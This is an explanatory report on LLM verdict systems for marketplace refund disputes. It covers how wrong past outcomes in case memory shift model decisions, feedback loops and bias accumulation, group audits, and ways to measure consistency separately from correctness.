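The archive held 468 past cases under the invented policies, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the outcomes at random. When DeepSeek saw the outcomes as recorded, its decisions shifted by 15.7 points toward the errors it saw. The goal, set in advance, was to remove at least 70% of this shift. The four versions of the check removed an estimated 31% to 50%, and none of these reductions was clearly different from zero.

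The verifiers' own mistakes explain part of the shortfall. A verifier that isn't shown the recorded outcomes makes the same mistakes whether the archive is perfect or corrupted, and the planned measure included those mistakes. With a perfect archive, the final decisions differed from ordinary ones 21.6% to 30.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% when DeepSeek decided again. The excess was statistically clear for only one of the four versions.

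A further analysis counted only shifts toward the reversed outcomes. The table shows these shifts in percentage points for random errors and for errors placed in the cases the search ranked highest. The last column gives accuracy on 44 requests with definite answers when the archive contained random errors.

| What DeepSeek saw | Random errors | Errors in top-ranked cases | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
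| Recorded outcomes | +18.3 | +40.2 | 94.7 |
| The same, with an instruction to work out each past case again | +10.8 | +39.2 | 97.0 |
| The same, majority of four attempts | +17.6 | +43.1 | 97.7 |
| Facts without outcomes | +2.9 | +16.7 | 96.2 |
| Outcomes decided again by DeepSeek | −2.0 | +4.9 | 97.0 |
| Outcomes decided again by Claude Haiku | +3.9 | +9.8 | 96.2 |
| No past cases | +7.8 | +18.6 | 89.4 |

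On this measure, deciding the cases again removed most of the damage. Taking a majority of four attempts didn't help, because each attempt saw the same wrong outcomes. Against random errors, leaving the outcomes out worked about as well as a verifier and took no extra work. The numbers are only a rough guide, since DeepSeek scored 18.6 without seeing any past cases (last row).

DeepSeek also had an advantage as a verifier, because the researchers kept many of the archive's cases only if DeepSeek decided them as intended. A marketplace's verifier would do worse on unwritten conventions, which it can't work out from the policy. It would also confirm any unfair refusal that reflects a bias it shares with the staff.

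### What a written rule would inherit

Yao and colleagues tested whole cases, not rules written from them, so any effect on verdict rules has to be inferred. Past outcomes would probably still influence new decisions, because a rule consists largely of an outcome and its conditions. A model might turn the three mistaken Steam approvals into the rule "Approve a refund if an update removed an advertised feature." This rule could do more damage than the cases. It omits the currency, the ban and the 120 hours of play, which might have warned a careful reader, and it applies to every game with a missing feature, even those that have little else in common with the three cases.

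The facts would probably have less influence, since a rule contains no other customers for the model to compare with the new one. Some influence might remain, because a rule that mentions "less than two hours of play" still draws the model's attention to a third hour.

Writing rules from groups of cases can also filter out scattered mistakes better than retrieving a few cases does, but it can make a shared bias worse. Suppose 10% of outcomes are wrong, the errors are independent, and a rule follows the majority of seven similar cases. The rule will be wrong only if at least four of the seven cases are wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. But errors caused by bias aren't independent. If staff refuse 60% of valid claims from one group of buyers, the same calculation gives a 71% chance that most of the seven are wrongful refusals. A rule written from them would then refuse everyone in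 the group, including the 40% whom the staff would have paid.

Direct evidence on wrong rules is limited. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) gave a model 30 tasks in simulated apps. It completed 40% of them with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, so it completed just one fewer task with wrong rules than with none. That is reassuring, but a model working in an app often sees an error message when a step fails, while a model deciding a refund dispute gets no sign that a refusal was a mistake.

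### When a system's own decisions become precedents

So far the mistakes have come from people. If the marketplace also stores the system's decisions as past cases, one human mistake can multiply.

Suppose a clerk wrongly refuses the first buyer whose parcel sat in a locker. The system retrieves the closest past cases for each later locker dispute. Without locker precedents, it would wrongly refuse 20% of such buyers. One wrong precedent raises this to 50%, two to 70% and three to 90%.

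1. The second locker buyer has a 50% chance of a wrongful refusal. Suppose it happens, and the refusal enters the record.
2. The third buyer's dispute now retrieves two refusals, and the chance rises to 70%.
3. If that buyer loses too, the fourth faces three refusals and a 90% chance of another.

The chance that all three later buyers lose is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 32%. If the clerk had made no mistake and no decisions were stored, the chance would be 0.2³, or 0.8%.

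Someone who then writes a rule from the four locker disputes will find that the buyer lost every time. All four cases support the rule "Refuse complaints after 24 hours, even if the parcel was in a locker", so it passes any majority test, even though it is based on one decision by one clerk. If the clerk later corrects the first case, the other three remain in the record and still support the rule.

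Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this loop in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, an agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. This tendency, which they call experience-following, helps if the stored output was right and spreads the error if it was wrong.

They compared four ways of adding results to the memory of three GPT-4o-mini agents. One agent answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. The table shows the percentage of successful tasks.

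| What entered the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing after the initial examples | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every result | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

The agent did worse when it stored every result than when it stored nothing new, although the difference was tiny for network attacks. To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's outputs in them with correct ones. With every result stored, the gap between the original and corrected runs widened as the agent completed more tasks.

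The quality of the check mattered a lot. Approval by a language model helped greatly with health records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with its original memory. Checks can also do harm when a system uses them to delete old entries. For network attacks, deleting entries that had led to poor results raised accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67% when the system judged those results by the known answers, but lowered it from 60.67% to 53.08% when a language model judged them.

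VERDICT's archive, which accepts a decision only if it matches the court's, resembles the last row of the table. A marketplace can't do this for disputes that only the system has decided, because it has no known answer to check the decision against.

Wang and colleagues point out that when agents write rules from their own experience, deleting a bad rule doesn't change the records of actions taken under it, and a model may write the same rule again from those records. They compared agents that stored their written guidance with agents that kept only the records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and then threw it away. The table shows their success rates in percent.

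| Model and tasks | Guidance stored | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Discarding the guidance worked better in all four settings. The results don't prove that bad rules lead to more bad rules, since stored guidance may also do harm because it doesn't suit the next task. The researchers also traced which rules the agent had seen before it wrote new ones. In most settings, a new rule was more often linked to poor results if one of those earlier rules was too. But hard tasks could have produced both the earlier and the later bad rules, and the published figures don't include the number of rules in each group.

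A marketplace can't easily discard its rules after each dispute, because managers need fixed wording to approve and buyers need to know what to expect. It is more practical to record which rules and precedents were in the prompt for every decision. When staff find a bad rule, they can then find the decisions it influenced and remove them from the record.

### Bias that builds up in memory

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested model-written verdict rules for demographic bias. The nearest experiment concerns stored conversations. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six models through 100 exchanges with a simulated user. In up to 30% of the exchanges, the user wrapped an ordinary question in a biased story, for example blaming a setback at work on a colleague's background. The researchers regularly asked the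 models to score people on matters such as the salary they should expect. The people differed in only one attribute.

The bias measure was the standard deviation of the groups' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so two groups averaging 60 and 70 would give a value of 5. For DeepSeek-V3.1 with one memory system, the value rose by 5.65 over 80 exchanges. It changed little for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. When the user expressed only one kind of bias, other kinds also increased in about 70% of the combinations tested.

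A fixed instruction to stay neutral helped only slightly, partly because it made models overcompensate in favour of some groups. Having a separate model inspect the retrieved memories and label the biased ones worked better, but the result depended on the inspector. The rise was 5.65 with no inspector, fell to 2.55 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and was slightly worse, at 6.25, with a small Llama model.

The researchers supplied all the biased remarks, so the experiment shows that some models pick up bias from stored text, but not whether a system would generate bias from its own decisions. Labelling would also be harder for a record of refunds, because an unfair pattern of refusals appears only when someone compares many entries, whereas a remark about a colleague's background is visible in a single one.

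### Audits by group

A marketplace can make that comparison with an audit. In the simplest kind, the auditor changes one detail of a dispute, such as the buyer's name, and checks whether the verdict changes. To measure a rule's effect, the auditor should run both versions of each dispute with and without the rule in the prompt. If the gap between groups is 3 points without the rule and 12 with it, the rule accounts for 9 points. This test misses proxies such as machine-translated wording, which stays in the complaint when the name changes. The marketplace should also compare how often real buyers in each group lose valid claims, which requires recording each buyer's group in a file that auditors can read but the deciding model can't.

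An audit should concentrate on close calls. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 pairs of emergency scenarios. In the six pairs that involved violence in progress, every model showed almost no bias. All the substantial differences came from the other nine pairs, which lacked such clear signs of danger. In a marketplace with 900 clear disputes and 100 close ones, a 20-point gap confined to the close ones would be only 2 points across all disputes.

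Auditors also shouldn't assume which group a bias will disadvantage. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mostly favoured women, younger people and African Americans when a request stated these attributes. Both models have long been superseded, but the same caution applies to any model that has learned to avoid one kind of discrimination.

Small audits can miss real differences between groups. If one group loses 30% of its close calls and another loses 40%, the marketplace needs roughly 350 close calls from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing many attributes, on the other hand, can produce false positives. In 96 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance, so Hu and colleagues tested whether each model had more significant results than that.

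### Reviewing outcomes and separating machine decisions

An audit can show that a rule is unfair, but to correct it, someone must work out which past cases were decided wrongly. Reviewers should see the facts and the policy without the recorded outcome, since the outcome could influence them as it influenced the models. They should start with the cases the system retrieves most often. In the test by Yao and colleagues, errors in top-ranked cases did about twice as much damage as errors placed at random.

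Appeals are a poor substitute for this review because they uncover mistakes only when the losing side complains, and buyers who struggle with the language may be the least likely to complain. Reviewers from the same team as the staff can also share their assumptions and may repeat the bias, so at least some reviewers should come from outside the team.

Keeping machine decisions out of the record is the most reliable way to stop the loop. But as the system takes over ordinary disputes and staff decide fewer of them, the record will grow old and consist increasingly of unusual cases. The marketplace can counter this by sending a small random sample of all disputes to staff, who decide them without seeing the system's verdict. A decision that a clerk approved after reading the system's answer should count as a machine decision, because the clerk may have followed the system.

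The marketplace will still want to keep the machine decisions for complaints and audits. It can store them separately, labeled with the model and rules that produced them, exclude them from retrieval, and never count them as support for a rule. If an independent reviewer later decides one of these disputes afresh, that decision can enter the record as a past case.

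## Measuring consistency and correctness separately

A marketplace can estimate how often its system is right by having staff decide a random sample of disputes from scratch. Consistency is a much poorer guide to correctness. A program that refuses every refund is consistent, even when a refund is due. Similarly, storing past answers would let any system give the same verdict whenever someone resubmits the same text, but it wouldn't improve the decisions.

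### Five measures

Let *p* be the chance that the system approves a particular request, which the marketplace can estimate by submitting the request many times.

- Repeat consistency is how often two runs on the same request give the same decision. For one request it is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and the system's score is the average over all requests.
- Like-case consistency is the share of like pairs that receive the same decision. The two requests in a like pair agree in every relevant fact, such as identical complaints from buyers with different names.
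- Separation is the share of contrast pairs in which the system decides both requests correctly. The two requests differ in one relevant fact that changes the right answer, such as whether the seller disclosed the fault.
- Agreement with the record is the share of decisions that match the recorded outcome.
- Correctness is the share of decisions that match an answer for the individual case that people reached without seeing the system's decision or its precedents.

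With a limited number of runs, it's better to count pairs than to use the formula. If a model approves a request in 14 of 20 runs, 106 of the 190 possible pairs of runs agree, or 56%. The formula gives 58%, which is slightly too high because it also counts each run as agreeing with itself.

Repeat consistency limits like-case consistency. Suppose the system approves a complaint 90% of the time under one name and 60% of the time under another. Its repeat consistency is 82% for the first version and 52% for the second, an average of 67%. But a decision on one version matches a decision on the other only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. The gap of 9 points is the square of the difference between the two approval rates, 0.3². This holds for any pair with approval rates *p* and *q*:

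average repeat consistency − like-case consistency = (*p* − *q*)²

A marketplace that measures both can therefore tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the name and how much would have occurred anyway.

### One hundred requests

In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 70 should be approved and 30 denied. One system follows a broad rule and approves them all. Another has no such rule and has a 0.8 probability of deciding each request correctly, independently on each run. Its repeat consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The table also includes a majority vote over three of the second system's runs, and a system that gets the same 80 requests right every time.

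| System | Repeat consistency (%) | Correctness (%) | Wrong approvals | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Right with probability 0.8 on each run | 68 | 80 | 6 | 14 |
| Majority of three such runs | 81 | 90 | 3 | 7 |
| Right on the same 80 requests every time | 100 | 80 | 6 | 14 |

The most consistent system isn't the most correct. The two systems with 80% correctness differ by 32 points in repeat consistency. The broad rule scores zero on separation because it approves both requests in every contrast pair, while the second system decides both requests correctly in 64% of pairs (0.8²).

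The choice of system depends on more than correctness. The broad rule never wrongly refuses a buyer a refund, but it makes 30 sellers pay refunds they don't owe. A marketplace that cared only about avoiding wrongful refusals would choose it.

### Bias and noise

Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of estimates into bias squared and noise. The same split works for verdicts. Let *y* be 1 if a request should be approved and 0 if not. The expected squared error on that request is

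(*y* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the squared bias, the system's persistent deviation from the right answer, and the second is the noise. Unfairness to one group and a missing exception are both kinds of bias in this sense. For yes-or-no decisions, the squared error is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

The broad rule has no noise. Its bias is 0 on 70 requests and 1 on the other 30, so its error rate of 0.30 comes entirely from bias. The second system has a bias of 0.2 on every request, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04, and noise of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, for a total error rate of 0.20.

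Repeat consistency equals 1 minus twice the noise, here 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. It does not measure bias. If the marketplace replaced the second system with the broad rule, it would remove 16 points of noise but add 26 points of bias, and a report that covered only consistency would show an improvement from 0.68 to 1.

Whether voting helps also depends on both consistency and correctness. Taking the majority of three runs helps when the model is usually right about a request and its errors vary from run to run. Voting changes nothing if the model always makes the same mistake. If the model is right about a request only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 35%.

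### Unstable answers to hard legal questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured the noise in real models' answers to 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one judge, usually on a panel of three, had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. Three models then answered each question 20 times, with randomness set to its minimum.

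| Model | Questions with mixed answers (%) | Agreement with the court (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4 | 46.4 |

Claude gave mixed answers on about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but agreed with the court no more often. The first column counts a question as mixed even if only one answer in 20 differed, and for GPT-4o and Gemini, the answers to many such questions were nearly unanimous. So the chance that a second answer from either model would contradict its first is much lower than 43% or 50%.

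Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini did worse, with a margin of error of about one point. But that margin treats all 10,000 answers as independent, when there were only 500 questions, each answered 20 times. The margin is probably closer to four points, in which case none of the three models is clearly better or worse than chance.

The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. The summaries may have favoured one side, or similar training may have given the models similar tendencies. Either way, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

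A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the same arguments differently on different runs. In a free-speech case, for example, they sometimes found that a restriction was no broader than necessary and sometimes that it was too broad. The judges had split too, so mixed answers may indicate a close question. That makes them useful for choosing disputes to send to a person.

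These models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the causes may well persist. Even at minimum randomness, a provider's servers can add numbers in different orders or use different hardware, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change an answer.

### Stable answers that are wrong

Sending mixed answers to staff won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how common these mistakes can be. The models read a contract and decided whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention the matter. In one test, four models judged one statement for each of 93 contracts. They did so 12 times, in four formats that varied the other statements shown and the answers requested.

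| Model | Accuracy (%) | Same answer all 12 times | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 75.3 | 84 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7 | 77 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.0 | 72 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7 | 76 | 70 |

Jev, the better model in the Reddit and Facebook moderation tests, was the most consistent and least accurate model here. It gave the same wrong answer all 12 times for 17 contracts, while Claude did so for six. In 13 of the 17, Jev answered that the contract mentioned the matter when it didn't. A marketplace system with this fault would repeatedly base decisions on grounds that its policies don't contain.

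Voting over three answers changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points on these contracts, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. About 74% of Jev's errors were on contracts where it was wrong every time, so no vote could correct them. Claude's share was 42%, but voting didn't help there either, since a vote can also overrule a correct answer.

Decisions can also change while accuracy stays the same. On an earlier set of 30 contracts, showing Qwen-3.5-4B more statements changed nine of its 90 answers. Four became right, four became wrong and one changed to a different wrong answer, so the number of correct answers stayed at 68. If the marketplace adds a rule and correctness stays at 80%, it should still check how many buyers now get a different verdict.

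### Case memories and consistency

One aim of storing cases is to make a model decide as it did before. *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, an August 2026 workshop paper by Yin and Leake, describes a simple memory built for this purpose. After a model answers a multiple-choice question, the system gives it feedback only on whether the answer was right. It then stores the question, answer and feedback as a case. For each new question, it retrieves the most similar stored case and adds it to the prompt.

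In the single version, the system stores every case, and a model that answered wrongly adds an explanation of its mistake. In the double version, the model gets a second attempt, and the system stores the case only if one of the attempts was right. Six models answered 1,985 questions in history, science and mathematics. The table shows some of the results, as percent accuracy on the first attempt.

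| Model and subject | No memory | Single | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4, mathematics | 78.8 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, mathematics | 83.0 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano, history | 82.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, science | 66.9 | 64.3 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, science | 86.5 | 86.5 | 87.1 |

Results differed significantly between no memory and the single version in four of the 18 combinations of model and subject. The gains were sometimes large, but they don't show whether the memory made answers more consistent. Yin and Leake propose that it would, but leave the question to future research.

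One way to test consistency is to fill two memories with the same cases in different orders and compare the model's decisions on new cases. A memory that makes a model repeat its early answers might do badly on this test, because those answers would depend on which cases came first. Resubmitting a buyer's old dispute is a weaker test, because the nearest stored case is the dispute itself, and a model that copies its earlier answer will look very consistent.

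The memory also introduced new mistakes. In history, GPT-4.1 nano with the double version correctly answered 23 questions that it had missed without a memory. Its total rose by only 11, so it must have missed 12 that it had previously answered correctly.

### Past verdicts as the right answer

Most accuracy figures for verdict systems compare the system's verdicts with past ones. If staff decided some of those disputes wrongly, say 10% of them, the score partly measures conformity to past verdicts rather than correctness.

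| System | Agreement with the record (%) | Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the staff, mistakes included | 100 | 90 |
| Always right | 90 | 100 |
| Right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the staff's | 86 | 95 |

Ranking systems by their agreement with the record of past decisions gives first place to a system that copies every mistake in it. Rules drawn from the same staff's decisions push a system towards repeating those mistakes, so an evaluation that uses only the record favours such rules.

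Whether a past verdict can be wrong depends partly on who gave it. A high court's decision on a disputed point of law helps to settle what the law is, so agreeing with the court is close to being correct. A clerk's refusal of a refund has no such authority. The Chinese criminal judgments used to test RLJP and VERDICT are somewhere in between, and high accuracy on them is best understood as skill at predicting what courts decide.

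In VerdictBench, the dataset behind CyberJurors, the right answer is the majority vote of 17 volunteer jurors. That vote is correct by definition for predicting what the platform will do, because the platform carries out the majority's decision. It is a less certain measure of who deserved to win. The 14 volunteers who supplied the disputes had reviewed 8,471 of them and agreed with the final verdict 80.3% of the time. Each volunteer's own vote was one of the 17, which raises the figure slightly.

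A system could exceed the 80.3%, because a majority of 17 jurors is more predictable than one juror. The vote counts better indicate the limit. About 13.9% of the disputes were decided unanimously, and about 9.1% ended 9–8. If the votes reflect how jurors in general would split, a fresh jury of 17 would repeat a 9–8 verdict only about 60% of the time and an 11–6 verdict about 90% of the time. Even a system that always chose the more popular side would then lose three or four percentage points overall on the 9–8 disputes alone.

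Against that standard, the system built by Sun and colleagues did badly on some close disputes. In a set decided by 11–6 votes, apparently for the buyer, the simulated jurors were right 36.8% of the time before discussing the case and about 46% afterwards. Noise in the human votes can't explain accuracy this far below half. The low accuracy suggests a bias towards sellers in close disputes, which the overall accuracy of nearly 73% hides.

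A convincing explanation doesn't show that a verdict matches the court's either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared human ratings of how comprehensively models reasoned about European human rights cases with whether the models predicted the court's decision. Across 60 answers, the correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship. A sample this small could miss a modest relationship, but a marketplace shouldn't let reviewers grade verdicts by how convincing the reasons sound.

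### Models compared with judges

Like-case consistency and separation both depend on which facts are relevant, and people disagree about that. Two experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran show how much this disagreement matters.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They independently varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and which outcome the precedent favoured. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, much as law students had done, whereas the judges did the opposite. Prompts designed to make GPT-4o act more like a human judge failed.

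In the second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, judges and models decided which state's law should apply after a driver gave a friend a lift and an accident injured the friend. The choice matters a great deal when one state's law is more favorable to the passenger. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the judge's home state used a firm rule or a flexible standard to choose the law. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

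The same answers support different conclusions depending on whether sympathy is relevant. If it is irrelevant, the models were excellent at treating like cases alike and the judges were poor at it. If it is relevant, the models failed to separate cases that differed in an important way. *Silicon Formalism* defines an "error" as a departure from the law, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion that the standard allows.

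Discretion can't justify all the judges' departures from the law, because they also made errors under the firm rule. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Still, the task was narrow and had a definite legal answer, and a model that applies the law literally should do best on such tasks.

Posner doubts that the models' formalism is a merit. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students are just as rigid and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He argued that models learn from the reasons courts publish, which may differ from what actually influences judges. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington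 Post*, left open whether the judges had shown fallibility or superior wisdom.

The argument for the models is that nobody can check whether a judge who departs from the law is being wise. A judge swayed by a likeable defendant may be correcting a harsh law, or may just prefer people who make a good impression. If a marketplace wants hardship to count, it can say so in its policy, and the same hardship will then count for every buyer.

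That answer works only if models can weigh a rule against hardship when told to. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that models did this poorly. They compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

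The models also varied much less than people did. Giving them precedents had little effect, whereas GPT-4o had responded strongly to precedent in the war crimes appeal. The two results may be compatible if the precedent settled the law in the appeal but only illustrated it in the later experiments.

Models can each give consistent answers and still disagree with one another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five systems on whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Two answers from Claude to the same question would therefore have agreed at least 92% of the time on average. A marketplace that switches models could keep its repeat consistency above 90% and still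 treat buyers quite differently after the switch.

### What consistency is worth

Consistency has value even when nobody can say which answer is right. If two buyers film the same leak and only one gets a refund, the other has a fair complaint, whatever the correct verdict was. Predictable decisions also let people plan. A seller who knows that disclosing a fault protects against refunds has a reason to disclose it, and parties who can foresee the verdict may settle without a dispute.

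Noise also gives buyers who resubmit refused claims an advantage over honest buyers who accept the first refusal. If the system wrongly approves a bad claim 20% of the time, a buyer who submits it three times has a 49% chance of at least one approval.

Consistency also makes appeals easier. A buyer can point to an identical case with a different outcome. A reviewer who finds one error caused by a rule can correct the rule and every decision that relied on it, whereas random errors have no common cause to correct. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (December 2025) similarly links inconsistent answers in business settings to unfairness and legal risk, though it accepts that consistency isn't always desirable.

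Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's supreme court removed a judge from office for deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Posner sees some value in leaving a close case to chance, but he would want a person to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

But a rule that wrongly refuses every buyer whose parcel sat in a locker still harms each of them, even though it treats them alike. A consistent error also falls on the same kind of person each time, while random errors are spread across everyone. Consistency helps with appeals only if somebody looks for the error, and staff who see the same refusal a hundred times may assume it is policy.

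Consistency is therefore a good tie-breaker between systems that are about equally correct. It is also a reasonable goal in disputes where independent people split evenly, since the marketplace has to choose some answer and can at least choose the same one for everyone. Where people agree on the answer, a marketplace shouldn't accept lower correctness in exchange for more consistency.

### An evaluation protocol

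A marketplace could test its verdict rules as follows.

1. Use later cases. Write the rules from disputes decided up to June and test them on disputes from July onwards, as Liao and colleagues did with judgments from 2025. Set aside any dispute that a change of policy affects.
2. Remove near-copies. Many of the history questions in the memory experiment shared a passage, so a stored case could contain much of the work for the next question. The marketplace should drop test disputes that involve the same listing or nearly the same text as a stored case, then report results for them separately, because a wrong stored outcome is most dangerous there.
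3. Get independent human answers. As in a review of past outcomes, hide the recorded outcomes and include people from outside the team. Yao and colleagues also had their three annotators judge each request separately, with the option of "insufficient information", before they settled on a joint answer.
4. Build pairs. For each of perhaps 100 disputes, make one copy with an irrelevant fact changed, as in the audits for bias, and another with a relevant fact changed. A manager should approve the list of relevant facts before anyone sees the results.
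5. Include two controls. One version of the system gets no rule, and another gets a rule drawn at random from the store. If the random rule changes the results as much as the right one, the system is responding to the presence of a rule and not to its content.
6. Repeat every decision at least five times, with the settings that the marketplace uses for real disputes.
7. Corrupt the record. Reverse 10% of the past outcomes at random, write the rules again, and test them against the same human answers. Then do the same with errors concentrated on one group of buyers.
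8. Report every measure by group and by difficulty, with wrong approvals and wrong denials listed separately. The annotators' first, separate answers give a simple measure of difficulty: a dispute is clear if all three agreed and close if they split.

Running the same disputes repeatedly is no substitute for testing more disputes. With 400 disputes and a correctness of about 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Running each dispute five times gives 2,000 decisions, but the margin barely shrinks if the system mostly gives the same answer each time.

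Human answers are the main expense, and sampling can reduce it. Suppose the system agrees with the record in 880 of 1,000 disputes. Reviewers decide all 120 disagreements and side with the system in 70 and the record in 50. They also decide a random 200 of the agreements and find that the system and the record were both wrong in 10, which suggests about 44 shared errors among the 880 and leaves 836 correct agreements. The system was therefore right in about 906 disputes (70 + 836) and the record in about 886 (50 + 836). Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed the shared errors, which are the ones that rules drawn from the record are most likely to cause.

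These invented results, in percent, show how to read the measures together. Staff had decided 10% of the test disputes wrongly, and every version is scored against the same unaltered test record.

| Version | Repeat consistency | Like-case consistency | Separation | Agreement with the record | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 84 | 80 | 55 | 74 | 78 |
| Random rule | 90 | 86 | 50 | 75 | 77 |
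| Verdict rules | 95 | 93 | 60 | 86 | 82 |
| Rules from a record with biased errors | 95 | 92 | 49 | 80 | 74 |

Verdict rules raise repeat consistency by 11 points, but a random rule alone raises it by six. The rules also raise agreement with the record by 12 points but correctness by only four. For yes-or-no verdicts, each additional match with a right outcome raises both measures by one, while each additional match with a wrong outcome raises agreement by one and lowers correctness by one. Eight of the 12 points must therefore come from matching right outcomes and four from matching wrong ones. The staff made ten mistakes in every 100 disputes, of which the system repeated three without rules and seven with rules.

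The last row matches the row above it in repeat consistency but is eight points lower in correctness. If most of that loss falls on the buyers whose outcomes the testers reversed, the rules drawn from the corrupted record systematically disadvantage those buyers, and this will be visible only in the results by group.
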